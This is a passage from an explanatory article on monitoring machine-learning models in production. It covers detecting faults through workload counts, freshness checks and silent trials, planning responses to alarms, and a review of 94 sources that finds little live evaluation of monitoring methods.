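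### Overrides and workload

The operational system already records how many cases enter the queue, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they override the recommendation. A sudden change in any of these figures is worth investigating.

Small changes are easier to detect when daily counts are added together. Suppose the lender scores 10,000 customers a day and the failed lookup cuts the daily queue from 500 to 450. The daily count typically varies by about 22 cases by chance, so a single day at 450 could be chance. Five such days in a row leave the total 250 short, which is far more than chance would explain. Real queues also vary with weekdays and holidays, so the total should be compared with totals from similar weeks.

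The software should also count time-outs and substituted values. Each of the lender's possible faults is easy to find with some methods and nearly impossible to find with others.

| Fault | Method likely to find it early | Methods likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A failed lookup returns zero | Count of failed lookups | Schema check, test cases sent straight to the model |
| "Late" now means more than 30 days late | Drift test, if the change affects many customers | Schema and freshness checks |
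| The payment table is a week old | Freshness check | Drift test |
| Live code reads only one of a customer's accounts | Calculating features both ways during the silent trial | Comparison with last month's data |
| A new model uses the old threshold | Silent trial of the new version, known cases | Input checks |
| Time-outs return the average score | Count of substituted values | Average score |
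| A large employer closes and more customers default | Comparison with outcomes | Input checks, known cases |

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The response plan should therefore name an owner who can switch off the recommendations without committee approval, and a deputy for when the owner is away.

The right response depends on the cause. Rolling back to the previous version helps if a new model or prompt is at fault, though a customer renting a model can do this only while the vendor still offers the old version. Rolling back won't repair a broken data feed, and retraining may make things worse by fitting the model to the bad data. Naveed and colleagues found that most published responses either retrain the model automatically or block unacceptable output. They recommend that new automatic responses start as suggestions to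 staff, then run with human approval, and only later run without it.

Staff also need something to use while the model is off. The lender could call everyone whose original ledger shows at least three late payments, which in this simple example selects the same customers as the model. But a fallback that uses the same broken lookup as the model will also fail. A hospital could return to its previous score, or show "no prediction available" instead of an empty field. The owner should try the fallback on a quiet day, because staff may have forgotten how to work without the model.

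The plan should also cover recommendations already sent, because repairing the lookup corrects only future scores. To find the customers who missed a call because of the fault, the lender needs to keep the inputs, score, model version and time of each request for longer than a fault is likely to last.

### Few live tests in a review of 94 sources

Most of these methods are standard advice, but researchers have rarely tested them in live use. In their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues collected 37 academic and 57 other sources on monitoring models in production. The largest group was 39 websites for monitoring tools. Of the 94 sources, 16 reported practitioners' experience and 78 presented an approach or tool.

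| Strongest form of evaluation | Academic sources | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Public dataset | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Private dataset | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| User study | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Fewer than one in eight approaches had been evaluated in live production. Evaluations mostly measured technical performance, such as accuracy and speed, and seldom measured whether monitoring helped staff or improved the organisation's results. The 45 sources without a formal evaluation include products that many companies use. For example, the software company Sentry advertises that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, which may be true, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the tool.

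Evidence on monitoring language models is especially limited. Of the 50 sources that covered generative AI, 46 were not academic publications and 33 were tool websites. Many of these tools use one language model to grade another's answers. Naveed and colleagues call for studies that compare such grades with human judgments across different models, subjects and periods.

They also divided a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the computers that run the system, and the application where people use the output. No source covered all five. A system without agents has only four layers, but only eight sources covered that many. Most concentrated on the model. Tools that monitor layers separately can show that scores have changed without showing where the problem began, and finding the cause was the difficulty mentioned most often, in 31 of the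 94 sources. Only two sources monitored changes in how inputs relate to outcomes.

Naveed and colleagues excluded methods without evidence of practical use from their review, so their counts leave out much laboratory research on drift. They also did not grade the quality of the sources. Companies may have test results that they don't publish, so the lack of a published evaluation doesn't mean that a method fails.

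### Widely recommended and shown to reduce harm

Detecting a fault reduces harm only if someone notices the alarm, finds the cause and acts before the bad recommendations do damage, so evidence that a method detects faults doesn't show that it reduces harm. El Arab and colleagues found many trials of medical AI, but trials of the systems for monitoring it were largely absent. They found little direct evidence from live use, much of it from radiology and nearly all from high-income countries.

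Silent trials have some of the best evidence that they detect problems. At Stanford and Great Ormond Street, they revealed lower accuracy before anyone relied on the models. Cancelling or repairing a model in response probably protects patients, but nobody appears to have compared hospitals that run silent trials with similar hospitals that don't.

Counting failed lookups and checking the age of a table measure the fault itself, so there is little doubt that they can detect it. At Google, refreshing one neglected table raised app installs by 2%, which suggests that repairs can be worthwhile. The arithmetic behind random audits holds for any model, as long as the auditors can recognise errors. The case for general drift tests is weaker, because drift often does no harm and harmful faults often cause little drift.

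Monitoring can also do harm. False alarms take up time that staff could spend on patients or customers, and misleading outcome data could lead a hospital to switch off a good model. A fair test would count these harms. A group of hospitals could introduce monitoring at randomly chosen sites first, then compare how many faulty recommendations reached staff at each site before someone stopped them, and what happened to the patients. The researchers would need to audit all the sites the same way, because hospitals with better monitoring would otherwise appear to have more faults.
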